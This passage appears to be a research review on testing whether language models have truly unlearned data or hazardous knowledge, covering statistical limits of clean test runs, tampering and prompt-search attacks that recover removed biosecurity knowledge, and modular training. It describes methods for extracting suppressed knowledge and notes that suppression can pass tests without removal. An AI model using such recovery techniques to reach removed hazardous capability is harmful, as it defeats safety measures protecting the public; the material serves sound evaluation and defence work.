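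Larger suites can also be more likely to detect a leak, even after correction for multiple tests. Suppose a leak of 2.5 standard errors shows on only one of the 12 probes, and the tester doesn't know which. With the Bonferroni correction, the full set detects it about 45% of the time. A suite of three has a more lenient threshold of 1.67% per probe and would detect the leak about 65% of the time if it included the right probe. But three probes chosen at random include that probe only a quarter of the time, which reduces the overall chance of detection to about 16%. The short suite is a better choice when a leak shows on most probes, or when the claim indicates which probes are relevant.

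*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviews 12 methods on WMDP and finds that multiple-choice accuracy, the usual measure, often overstates success because it ignores what the model writes. It also finds that a model's vulnerability to further training differs substantially depending on whether that training covers the forgotten subject or other subjects. A suite with only one relearning test would have to omit one of these cases. *MUSE* lists the recovery of data from internal activations among the things it does not test.

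Developers can also tune their models to a fixed public suite. Dorna and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed which metrics to use for choosing a model and which to keep for its final evaluation. If developers tune on the whole suite, a good score may be weak evidence of how the model would do on any other probe.

Feng and colleagues provide much of the evidence on false alarms, but they do not recommend testing less. They want testers to state a limit on how much information a probe may add to the model, and to report leaks across several answer formats. They would also treat clear evidence that a model has memorised a forget-set passage as proof that unlearning failed, but treat a negative result on the same test as inconclusive.

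## The case that no set of tests can settle the claim

No number of clean results can prove a forgetting claim, though a leak can refute it. The fourth group of researchers argues that any kind of test may miss a route that still reaches the knowledge, an objection others raise only against questions. Testers can add readouts and relearning tests, but they can't test a route that nobody has invented yet. On this view, more testing alone cannot justify trust in the claim. The developer has to either claim only what the tests covered or make the model in a way that gives people reason to expect the knowledge to be absent.

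The formal definition of unlearning shows how much a test would have to cover. In a common version, which Yoon and colleagues set out, an unlearned model X matches a retrained model Y if, for every possible set of outcomes S,

Pr[X in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Y in S] + δ

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. The two tolerances, ε and δ, are small numbers fixed in advance. S can be anything a tester might look for, such as the reply "a beekeeper" to a question in Hindi about the father of Teodor Halvane, the invented novelist. Suppose the retrained model gives that reply 2% of the time by luck, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The unlearned model may then give it at most 3.2% of the time. The definition makes this promise for every S at once, while a tester can check only a few.

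### What a run of clean results proves

Suppose a tester picks n questions of one kind at random, puts them to an unlearned model and finds no leak. Let p be the leak rate for that kind, meaning the share of all such questions that would leak. If the questions are independent, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the highest p that would still give a clean run 5% of the time:

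(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a model leaks nothing in 300 test questions, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is at most about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. That still allows 10,000 leaks in a million questions of the same kind. To bring the limit down to one leak in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 questions without a leak.

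The rule holds only if the test results are independent, and in unlearning benchmarks they often aren't. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so 300 questions cover only 15 authors. If a model tends to remember either everything about an author or nothing, the tester has closer to 15 independent results than 300, and the model could still leak information about up to 18% of authors.

The rule also needs a clear verdict on each question, which a multiple-choice test does not give. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options scores 0.25 + 0.75k on average. If it scores exactly 25% on 300 questions, its true score could still be about 29% because of chance variation, so k could be as high as 5.5%.

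Even a very long clean run says nothing about other kinds of probe. Three hundred direct questions in English do not limit the leak rate for questions in Hindi, or for a relearning test. To say something about kinds that nobody tried, the tester would have to treat the kinds themselves as a random sample from all possible kinds. If m kinds come out clean, the highest share of kinds that could still leak, with 95% confidence, is

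1 − 0.05^(1/m)

| Clean kinds of probe | Share of all kinds that could still leak |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If eight kinds of probe find no leak, up to 31% of the rest could therefore still find one. To get that limit below 5%, the tester needs 0.95^m ≤ 0.05, where m is the number of kinds that find no leak. So m must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 kinds, which is more than twice the 28 cells in the grid of probes.

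But testers choose the kinds of probe they know and have the resources and access to run, which are also the ones developers are most likely to have prepared for. They couldn't choose at random, because nobody has a list of all possible kinds. Attackers look for a kind that works, so a model that leaks to 5% of kinds may be no safer from them than one that leaks to 31%.

The assumption can also make the number of tests too high. Kinds of probe that share structure tend to succeed or fail together, so a tester needs fewer of them. The figure of 59 is therefore best used to illustrate how little a few clean results prove when the tester knows nothing about how the kinds are related.

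### Real deletions that tests miss

A tester normally can't tell whether a surprising result reflects the model or the test. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) removed this doubt by using deletions they knew to be real. They trained 502 models on two sets of photographs, one of pets and one of aircraft. To delete a photograph, they retrained the model without it. They ran a membership inference test, which uses a model's responses to judge whether an example was in its training data.

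The test missed many of the deletions at the allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, although it did better than chance on average. For 7.8% of the targets in one comparison, it detected the deletion only when it used more dimensions of the model's internal activations than the final layer reads. One of these targets was a photograph of an English cocker spaniel. The test missed its deletion with the 36 dimensions available to the final layer and found it with 256. With all 512 it still found the deletion, but false alarms rose to 8%, above the limit. The test missed the deletion of an American bulldog at every setting.

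This test could not have shown that a developer had deleted the bulldog photograph, because the result would have been much the same if the developer had done nothing. That may be only because one photograph among 3,680 affected the model so little that there was nothing to leak. The spaniel is a better warning, since its deletion did have an effect that the narrower test missed. However, each photograph had only one retrained model, so these cases don't show how often the test would miss the same deletion.

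Luo and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the range of deletion requests a method can fulfil while keeping the model useful. This differs from the coverage of a set of tests, since a method could fulfil every request even if testers checked it with only one kind of probe.

### How many deletions a set of features can tell apart

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what a set of measurements can distinguish. Suppose there are n training examples, any one of which someone may ask to delete. For each deletion, an evaluator turns the model's responses before and after into a list of d numbers, called features, and uses them to compute one score per example to show whether that example has gone. Each score is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of the features.

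A useful score is high for its own example's deletion and low for all others. Let a be the lowest value it may take when its own example has gone, and b the largest size it may have, positive or negative, when a different one has gone. The ratio ρ = b/a then measures how strongly the scores may react to the wrong deletion. Finally, let r be the rank of the n feature lists, which is the number of independent directions in which they point. If every score meets the two conditions, then

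d ≥ r ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

With n = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the right-hand side is 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.04) = 100 ÷ 4.96 ≈ 20.2. Since the rank is a whole number, the evaluator needs at least 21 independent features. If the scores must not react to wrong deletions at all, ρ is 0 and the evaluator needs 100.

The proof arranges the scores in a table with a row for each deletion and a column for each score, then divides each column by its score for the right deletion. The diagonal now consists of n ones, and no other entry is larger than ρ. By a standard inequality, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most the rank times the sum of all the squared entries, so

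n² ≤ r × (n + n(n − 1)ρ²)

and rearranging gives the bound. For a fixed ρ of 0.2, the bound never exceeds 25, however many examples there are. A second bound in the paper keeps growing with the logarithm of n, but it includes a constant with no stated value.

The bound applies only to linear scores, and an evaluator with enough features may still fail. The bound is also on the number of features, not the number of kinds of probe. One readout of a 512-number activation could supply all 21 features, and 21 kinds of probe might supply only one if they always agree. The result therefore supports the general worry that a test may lack the information to detect its target, but it doesn't establish how many kinds of probe a forgetting claim needs.

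A toy experiment shows the same problem. Luo and colleagues trained small models on the 256 combinations of 16 colours and 16 shapes, leaving out one combination at a time, and sampled 1,020 outputs from each model for each trial. Evaluators that counted combinations identified all 256 missing ones, but evaluators that counted colours and shapes separately in the same outputs could not reliably identify any. If the red circle is missing, red things and circles both become slightly rarer, but red things also become rarer when another red shape is missing, and circles when a circle of another colour is missing.

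A test can also give the same result for a partial deletion as for a complete one. Suppose someone asks to delete records 1 and 2, and the score responds only to the loss of record 1. The score will correctly stay low when records 3 and 4 are deleted instead, so a tester who tries only unrelated deletions will think it works. In an example with 16 records, linear scores could pass this check for all 120 possible pairs, but they passed for none when the check also included deletions of just one of the two requested records.

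In a simulation where every score met the required error rates, all 256 targets passed on the observed rates with 512 trials per model. But those trials were too few to confirm even one target with statistical confidence across all the comparisons. Confirming all 256 took 4,096 trials.

The evidence on unlearning methods is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, only retraining covered every target in the toy task, which is true of the main comparison, where most methods got 80 updates. With 800 updates, five of 28 configurations also covered all 256 targets. The tests with language models were also small and used invented facts.

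### Claiming only what the tests covered

A developer can avoid much of the problem by making a smaller claim than "The model has forgotten Halvane", which is a statement about every possible probe. The developer could instead report that "in 300 direct questions in English, drawn at random from a published list, the model revealed no more than the reference model". Anyone with the same access can repeat that test.

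The same concern led Yoon and colleagues to propose reserving "unlearning" for claims of equivalence to retraining. Many other targets depend on a policy that defines what the model must forget. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or the films. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Passing a test for such a target shows that the model follows the policy as one tester interpreted it.

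Using "unlearning" more strictly doesn't make the claim easier to test. A claim to match a retrained model specifies which data to delete, but it covers everything the model does. Yoon and colleagues therefore ask for more evidence from anyone who makes it. They want the developer to say where the reference model came from, what it fails to approximate, and how far the unlearned model is from it on both forgotten and retained material.

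They also want tests of derived capabilities, which are abilities that a model gained from the forget set and can use beyond its examples. In their example of a model trained on another firm's worked mathematics, the tester would set new problems unlike those in the firm's data. Suppose the original model solves 60% of them, the reference model 45% and the unlearned model 58%. The data added 15 points, and 13 of them remain after unlearning. The tester should also check whether further training, or another change after unlearning, brings back abilities that the reference model lacks.

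Poisoned data needs a different test because the attacker planted it to change the model's behaviour rather than to teach it facts. If the data trained the model to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears, the tester should measure how often the trigger still works. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour.

These proposals improve the evidence but leave it incomplete. The forget set may have contributed to many abilities, so a tester has to guess which ones to examine. Without a retrained reference, nobody can tell how much of an ability came from the forget set. Some critics also doubt that a retrained model is the right standard, because it may have learned the same fact from another document or may invent an answer where it lacks one. Yoon and colleagues reply that neither behavior is a failure of unlearning,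 and that a developer who wants the model to stay silent should claim and test that separately.

Others would keep "unlearning" as a general term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept this as a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a matching test. That seems enough to prevent the confusion, and researchers are more likely to adopt it than to give up a familiar word.

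The main objection to narrower claims is that they may be too narrow to be useful. Suppose a model once contained knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and a test with 300 listed questions finds no trace of it. Someone deciding whether to release the model learns little from that result, because an attacker will try other questions.

### Evidence that the provider creates

The other way to earn trust is to produce evidence while making or changing the model. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose this for people who ask a company to delete their data. They want the company to be able to show that it treated that data differently from the rest, a property they call auditability.

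The company keeps both the original and the unlearned model and compares the probabilities they give to each word of an answer:

gap = average over the answer's words of (log probability in the original model − log probability in the unlearned model)

If the original model gives "beekeeper" a probability of 0.6 and the unlearned model gives it 0.0015, the word is 400 times less likely and the gap is about 6. Auditability is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from the forget set has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answer from the retain set. A value of 1 means that every answer in the forget set has a larger gap than every answer in the retain set.

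Some unlearning methods leave too little difference for this. GapWiden, the first part of the proposal, trains such a model further until the average gap on forget-set answers reaches about 6, while holding the gap on retained answers near zero. But a large gap can make the model's replies look odd, which tells outsiders whose data the company deleted. GapVeil, the second part, hides this:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
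2. The system measures the draft's gap and releases the draft if the gap is small.
3. If the gap is large, the original model drafts again without the content words of the rejected draft.
4. After three further attempts, the system releases the draft with the smallest gap.

Tiwary and colleagues tried this with 11 unlearning methods. On TOFU's largest forget set, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, average auditability rose from 0.944 to 0.997. The score for retained knowledge rose from 0.631 to 0.955, because the original model now wrote the answers. On MUSE's news articles, auditability also rose, but the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380. The forgotten and retained articles share many names and themes, so the system rejected answers it should have allowed.

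This is seriously flawed as evidence of deletion, because the model that drafts the answers still has all the knowledge, and step 4 may release a draft that the system has just flagged as suspicious. By Yoon and colleagues' standard, the system filters outputs and does not count as unlearning. The weights must also stay secret, since Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone who obtained them might use the gap to extract the data the company was asked to delete.

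The gap shows that the two models differ on the requested data, but suppression can produce that difference as well as removal can. GapWiden trains directly on the gap, so a high value mainly shows that this training worked. A model retrained without the data might well give "beekeeper" a probability above 0.0015, because beekeeping is a plausible trade.

The person who asked for the deletion also has to trust the company's calculation. Tiwary and colleagues choose the best of four statistics for each method. For one method, three of the statistics separated the two sets perfectly, while the fourth ranked them in exactly the wrong order. Cryptographic proofs of how a company trained its model may not remove the need for this trust. Tiwary and colleagues cite work showing that a company can forge the training record by reordering the data.

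### Knowledge in modules that developers can switch off

A developer can also plan for removal before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* filtered hazardous documents out of the training data, but with this method a developer who wants several versions of a model, each with different knowledge, has to train each one separately. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to get the same result from one training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject.

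When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its shared weights and the virology module to predict the next word. Training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Much of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete or leave out for users who don't need it. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations of modules.

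Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. They first tested GRAM on two million children's stories sorted by topic. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, the model scored 0.61 on that topic, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without those stories. Both scores are well above zero because much of what helps predict a story about a deadline also appears in other stories.

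The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module removed ability in a subject about as well as filtering had. In a relearning test, they trained each model on roughly half a million tokens from the removed subject. The GRAM and filtered models regained little, while a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning recovered almost to the level of a model trained on everything.

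GRAM has an advantage over filtering when some of the data is unlabelled. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data. The filtered model then learned from the sensitive documents that had lost their labels. The GRAM model also saw these documents, but all its modules were switched on, so the relevant module could absorb much of the knowledge. Deleting the modules removed more of the ability than filtering did.

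This is stronger evidence than a clean set of questions, because it gives a reason to expect the knowledge to be absent from the weights that remain. But the separation is incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, training updated the shared weights on about half of the sensitive batches, although Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes them as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. Some virology may therefore have entered the shared weights, and only tests can show how much.

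Anthropic notes that the tests so far measure how well a model predicts text, not what a person could do with it, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in its commercial models. The gap between a full model and one without its virology module grew with model size, but Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at the removed subject in absolute terms. They also expect a larger relearning test to recover some of the ability, even from filtered models.

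Modules also can't handle most deletion requests, because a developer has to choose their subjects before training and can't make one for every person who might later ask a company to delete their data. Someone must also decide which documents count as virology, and a mislabeled document may put knowledge meant for the module into the shared weights. A developer who publishes the weights has to leave the module out, since anyone who receives it can switch it on.

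A model made this way therefore still needs tests, but a clean result counts for more. Suppose a set of tests finds remaining knowledge 70% of the time when there is some, and never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that an ordinary unlearning method leaves the knowledge in the weights in 80% of cases. After a clean result, the chance that it is still there is

0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 55%

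If a modular training process leaves the knowledge behind in only 20% of cases, the same clean result reduces the chance to

0.2 × 0.3 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

The percentages in this example are invented. To use the calculation for a real model, a developer would have to test other models made by the same process to find out how often that process fails.

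## How much different probes overlap, and how many are needed

The number of probes a claim needs depends on how often different probes flag the same models. If every model that leaks under relearning also leaked to a paraphrase, a tester could run just one of the two, and a short suite would be enough. If some models leak only to paraphrases and others only under relearning, skipping any kind of probe risks missing a leak. Supporters of a short suite mostly assume the first case, and supporters of wide testing the second. A few researchers have begun to test which is closer to the truth by running many kinds of probe on many unlearned models.

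### Three ways to count distinct probes

The results in this table are invented. They show which of eight unlearned models leak to each of four kinds of probe.

| Model (illustration) | Direct question | Paraphrase | Internal readout | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | leak | leak | leak | leak |
| B | leak | leak | leak | leak |
| C | leak | leak | leak | – |
| D | leak | leak | – | – |
| E | – | – | leak | – |
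| F | – | – | – | leak |
| G | – | – | – | leak |
| H | – | – | – | – |
| New leaks found | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last row gives the simplest count. The tester runs the probes one after another and records how many new leaking models each one finds. Here, paraphrases find no new ones and relearning finds two. These counts depend on the order, since the direct question would have found no new ones if the paraphrases had come first.

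Another way to measure overlap is to leave out one kind of probe and try to predict its results from the others. If a tester predicts that the omitted probe will agree with direct questions, the prediction is right for all eight models with paraphrases, six with the readout, and four with relearning, which is no better than chance. The tester can therefore safely drop the paraphrases but not the relearning test.

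The third way turns the correlations between probes into an effective number, which is how many unrelated probes would carry about as much variety. The tester puts the correlations in a square table and computes its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. For m probes with eigenvalues λ₁ to λₘ,

effective number = (λ₁ + … + λₘ)² ÷ (λ₁² + … + λₘ²)

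In the illustration, direct questions and paraphrases correlate at 1, each correlates with the readout at 0.5, and relearning correlates with nothing. The eigenvalues are about 2.37, 1, 0.63 and 0, so the four probes count as 16 ÷ 7, or about 2.3. When every pair of probes has the same correlation r, the formula reduces to

effective number = m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r²)

Eight probes with a correlation of 0.7 between each pair are equivalent to about 1.8 independent probes (8 ÷ 4.43). If the correlation is 0.2, they are equivalent to about 6.3 (8 ÷ 1.28).

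The effective number depends on the formula. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, measure how many directions a set of activations spans by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest one. Applied to the eight probes, their formula gives 1.4 instead of 1.8, and 3.3 instead of 6.3. Testers can therefore use an effective number to compare two suites, but not to decide how many probes to run. In the illustration, the effective number is 2.3, but the tester needs three kinds of probe to find all seven leaking models.

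### Eleven tests on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of overlap, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn WMDP's biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model at different stages of each run. Adding one public model gave them 65 models. They ran 11 tests on each model and recorded how much each test raised its accuracy on the WMDP questions.

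Five of the tests changed only the text the model received, although some of them used the model's weights to find that text. The other six changed the model itself. Two altered its activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three trained it further. Of those three, one trained it on unrelated text and two trained it on biology text. The two biology tests differed in how much of the model they could change.

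To compare the methods, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means the model guesses on biosecurity and has lost nothing else. Circuit breaking lowered WMDP accuracy by 44 points and a combined measure of general ability by 1, so its score is 43 ÷ 45, or about 0.96. The table shows the best version from five of the eight methods. ELM trains a model to write about the subject as a novice would.

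| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP accuracy before the tests | After the strongest text-level test | After the strongest test that changed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

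A tester who used only text-level tests would have passed circuit breaking, because the strongest of them raised its score by only two points. But brief further training brought back most of what circuit breaking had seemed to remove. Only TAR resisted such training, and it had damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

Che and colleagues measured the overlap with principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of tests that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation across the 11 tests, so the tests did not all measure separate weaknesses. By the effective-number formula, the 11 tests are equivalent to at most about 3.8 separate tests, and to fewer if the first combination explains most of the variation.

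However, the tests with the biggest effects probably dominate the analysis behind the 89% figure, because Che and colleagues centred the scores but describe no step that puts the tests on a common scale. In the table, further training raised accuracy by up to 47 points, while text-level tests raised it by no more than 14. A small leak that appears in only one text-level test could fall within the remaining 11%. Che and colleagues also gave more weight to models with higher unlearning scores, so TAR and gradient difference hardly influenced the result.

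The five text-level tests overlapped most, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 across the 65 models, which makes them equivalent to between about 1.05 and 1.5 unrelated tests. Correlations among the tests that changed the model were weaker and more varied. But all five text-level tests used the same multiple-choice questions and changed only the words around them, so their high correlations are little evidence of whether a direct question can replace a reversed or several-step one. Che and colleagues also tried translated questions and prompts with many examples, but left them out of the analysis because they consistently failed to recover anything.

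### Predicting one test from another

A developer of a closed model cares most about text-level tests that nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues simulated this by treating each text-level test as unknown and trying to predict its results from the tests that changed the model. Four of the six model-changing tests predicted the results fairly well: the two that altered activations, the one that deleted weights, and further training on unrelated text. Further training on biology text behaved differently from all the other tests.

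The UK AI Security Institute supplied a stricter check, a private text-level test that most of the researchers could not see. Correlations with this test were weaker. The effects of deleting weights and of training on unrelated text still predicted its results, but the effects of altering activations no longer clearly did.

Training on biology text was a poor predictor of how much the other tests would recover, but a good upper limit. The stronger of its two versions recovered at least as much as the best text-level test on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the institute's private test on 60. If this training recovers little from a model, a text-level test will probably not recover much either.

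A high relearning score shows that someone with the weights can recover the knowledge, but it is almost no help in predicting how easily a user could reach it through text. Across the best versions of all eight methods, the ranking by accuracy after the strongest text-level test has a correlation of about −0.16 with the ranking by accuracy after the strongest test that changed the model.

Che and colleagues also tested whether adding tests that change the model improves a forecast of the worst text-level result. They fitted a linear regression on all but one of the unlearning methods, predicted the results for the omitted method, and repeated this for each method. With four tests as predictors, the correlation between forecast and result was 0.77 using only text-level tests and 0.83 when tests that change the model were also allowed. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of variation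 explained rose from about 59% to 69%. Each of the five most accurate sets of three tests included at least one that changed the model.

Part of that gain may come from having more sets to choose from. Holding out one text-level test left five, including the institute's, and these form only five sets of four. Adding the six tests that change the model makes 330 sets, and the best of 330 will tend to look better than the best of five even if the extra tests are useless. Adding them brought no consistent improvement for the average text-level result, as opposed to the worst. However, Che and colleagues think their experiment understates the value of the added tests, because the two strongest text-level tests were so alike (a correlation of 0.88) that holding one out still left a near copy. For the same reason, 0.83 is probably too optimistic for a truly new kind of test.

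Predictions also weakened when the questions changed. The models' WMDP scores correlated at 0.64 with their scores on a separate biology evaluation from the institute. After Che and colleagues accounted for that relationship, most of the tests that change the model added little. They also repeated the main analysis on nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Three combinations explained 96% of the variation among these models, but nine models are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the link between the two families of test was unclear.

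The 65 models are also less varied than 65 independent models would be, because they all come from one original model and versions saved from the same run resemble each other. For judging how a new unlearning method will behave, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 65.

### Five tests on ten unlearned models

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) provide a second set of results from many probes on the same models. They applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, separately for WMDP's biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. One method, OrthoGrad, adjusts each training step to interfere less with the retained examples.

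The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25% on average and the original models scored 69% and 66%. A score below 30% counts as a pass. Scoring any of the tests requires the probabilities of the answer letters. The prompt search also requires the weights of both the unlearned and the original model, while the other tests only add text before the question. For the added examples, the table shows the highest score from three different sources of examples.

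| Model and method | Direct question | Added examples | Prompt search | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | pass (25.0) | pass (24.7) | pass (28.1) | pass (25.7) | pass (24.8) |
| Llama, ELM | fail (33.2) | fail (39.1) | fail (49.1) | pass (25.9) | pass (25.0) |
| Llama, NPO | pass (29.5) | pass (26.5) | fail (54.2) | pass (25.3) | pass (25.3) |
| Llama, SimNPO | pass (26.1) | pass (24.7) | fail (60.1) | pass (24.7) | pass (24.7) |
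| Llama, OrthoGrad | pass (27.4) | pass (24.8) | fail (62.5) | pass (24.7) | pass (24.7) |
| Zephyr, RMU | fail (31.7) | pass (28.6) | fail (36.4) | fail (30.9) | pass (26.1) |
| Zephyr, ELM | pass (26.6) | fail (55.8) | fail (49.3) | fail (45.8) | fail (54.1) |
| Zephyr, NPO | pass (25.3) | pass (24.7) | fail (51.7) | pass (27.2) | pass (24.7) |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | fail (45.6) | pass (26.8) | fail (41.4) | pass (27.8) | fail (33.5) |
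| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | fail (30.7) | pass (28.8) | fail (47.4) | pass (28.4) | pass (29.6) |

The prompt search alone would have identified every model that failed any test. It found leaks in nine of the ten models, and the other tests found none in the tenth. The same was true of the cybersecurity questions.

The search is also the test most likely to raise a false alarm. Feng and colleagues found that a string from such a search added about 14 points to the score of a model that had never gone through unlearning, and Diamant and colleagues did not run a control model that lacked the knowledge. Chance is also a strict baseline, since the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text scored about 40% on the same 1,273 questions. That model had a different design, so its score is only a rough guide. The pattern still holds with a pass mark of 40%, as eight models then fail and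 the search detects all eight.

Llama with RMU was the only model to pass every test, and it did so by losing far more than its knowledge of biosecurity. Diamant and colleagues wrote 100 safe but expert-level biology questions on neighbouring topics. The original Llama answered all of them correctly, while the RMU version answered 26% correctly, about the score expected from guessing. After RMU for cybersecurity, Llama also passed every test, and its MMLU score fell from 60% to 23%. A model this damaged would pass almost any probe, so its results can't show whether the probes agree.

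The methods are ranked from lowest accuracy, which is best, to highest. Their ranking changed a good deal between direct questions and the prompt search.

| Model and subject | Order on direct questions | Order under the prompt search | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biosecurity | RMU, SimNPO, OrthoGrad, NPO, ELM | RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO, OrthoGrad | 0.10 |
| Zephyr, biosecurity | NPO, ELM, OrthoGrad, RMU, SimNPO | RMU, SimNPO, OrthoGrad, ELM, NPO | −0.90 |
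| Llama, cybersecurity | RMU, SimNPO, OrthoGrad, ELM, NPO | RMU, ELM, SimNPO, OrthoGrad, NPO | 0.70 |
| Zephyr, cybersecurity | OrthoGrad, ELM, RMU, NPO, SimNPO | RMU, SimNPO, OrthoGrad, ELM, NPO | −0.10 |

Correlations over five methods are very unstable, and some of the gaps between methods are less than a point. Even so, RMU ranked first every time under the search, while a different method ranked first under direct questions in both Zephyr comparisons. The ranking changed much less when Shah and colleagues replaced RWKU's questions with several-step ones, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the old one. Switching from ordinary questions to a search that uses the weights may affect a ranking more than rewording the questions does.

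### Results that do not fit a single scale

These tests do not all seem to measure one underlying trait, since a method that resists one kind of further training can be weaker against another. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested 12 methods on the same original model that Che and colleagues used, and found that which methods held up better could depend on the subject of the further training. Methods that lower the probability of the forgotten answers, such as NPO, generally did better when the training covered the forgotten subject, while methods that scramble activations, such as RMU, could do better when it covered something unrelated, such as school mathematics.

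The two studies also disagree about which kind of further training resembles a text-level test. Che and colleagues found that training on unrelated text predicted text-level results, while training on biology text followed a separate pattern. Fan and colleagues found that prompt-search results more closely followed those from training on the forgotten subject. Differences in design could explain the disagreement. Che and colleagues included half-finished versions of each method and used five text-level tests. Fan and colleagues used finished models and one prompt search, and trained on specific tasks instead of general text. Until someone runs both designs on the same models, testers have no good reason to use only one kind of further training.

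A probe's value can also depend on what the model was meant to forget. Fan and colleagues report that storing an NPO model's weights at much lower precision raised its score on MUSE's questions about the books it was meant to forget from 2.1 to 30.3. The same step left an NPO model's WMDP accuracy at 28%. A tester who had tried this probe only on WMDP might have dropped it as useless.

Peleg and colleagues looked for a single measurement inside the model that would predict the results of several recovery tests. They compared a model's activations on a question about a subject such as Harry Potter with its activations on the same question with the name replaced. The differences tend to point the same way across questions if the model has knowledge of the subject, and scatter otherwise. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then ran four recovery tests on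 the resulting models.

One measure of scatter was associated with less recovery when the tester added examples to the prompt (rank correlation −0.51), but related measures were associated with more recovery when the tester altered the activations (0.48) or searched for a prompt (0.45). None of them predicted the results of a membership inference test. These results don't fit the idea of a single scale, on which more scatter should mean less recovery in every test.

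This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence against a shared scale. Adding examples recovered almost nothing from any model, so there was little to predict. For the prompt search, the sign turned negative when Peleg and colleagues examined single late layers in 11 of the runs. They also didn't report how well the four recovery tests predicted one another, which would be a more direct test of a shared scale.

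Models that handle images as well as text can also be probed with pictures. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-MMUnlearning* that such a model may omit a fact from its answers to written questions but still reveal it when shown a picture. They also note that researchers often test unlearning methods for these models against only one or two types of attack, which leaves too little data to calculate any overlap.

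### Leaks that a correlation hides

A correlation between probes is calculated across many models, so one exceptional model barely changes it. Suppose a tester runs two probes on 50 models. Both flag the same 25, and the second also flags one more. The correlation is 0.96, and the two probes have an effective number of 1.04. A tester who drops the second probe will pass a model that leaks, even though the probe is almost entirely redundant by that measure.

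ELM on Zephyr is a real case of this kind. It scored 26.6% on direct biosecurity questions, close to chance, but 54.1% in the second conversation and 55.8% with added examples. No other Zephyr model rose above 34% in either test. A tester who had studied only the other four methods could reasonably have concluded that conversations and added examples recover little, and dropped both. The prompt search would still have caught ELM, but it requires access to the weights.

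The correlations also come from methods that weren't designed to pass the tests in question. Once a suite is public, a developer can train a model against it, and results on that suite then no longer predict results on other tests. TAR, a method built to resist relearning, illustrates how this could happen. It withstood nearly all of the further training that Che and colleagues tried, yet Shone and Dunlap concluded that it only suppresses the answers. A tester who trusted relearning as an upper limit would have passed it. In related work on refusal safeguards, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which developers often reported resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers found that the best safeguards lasted only several hundred.

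### What each kind of claim needs

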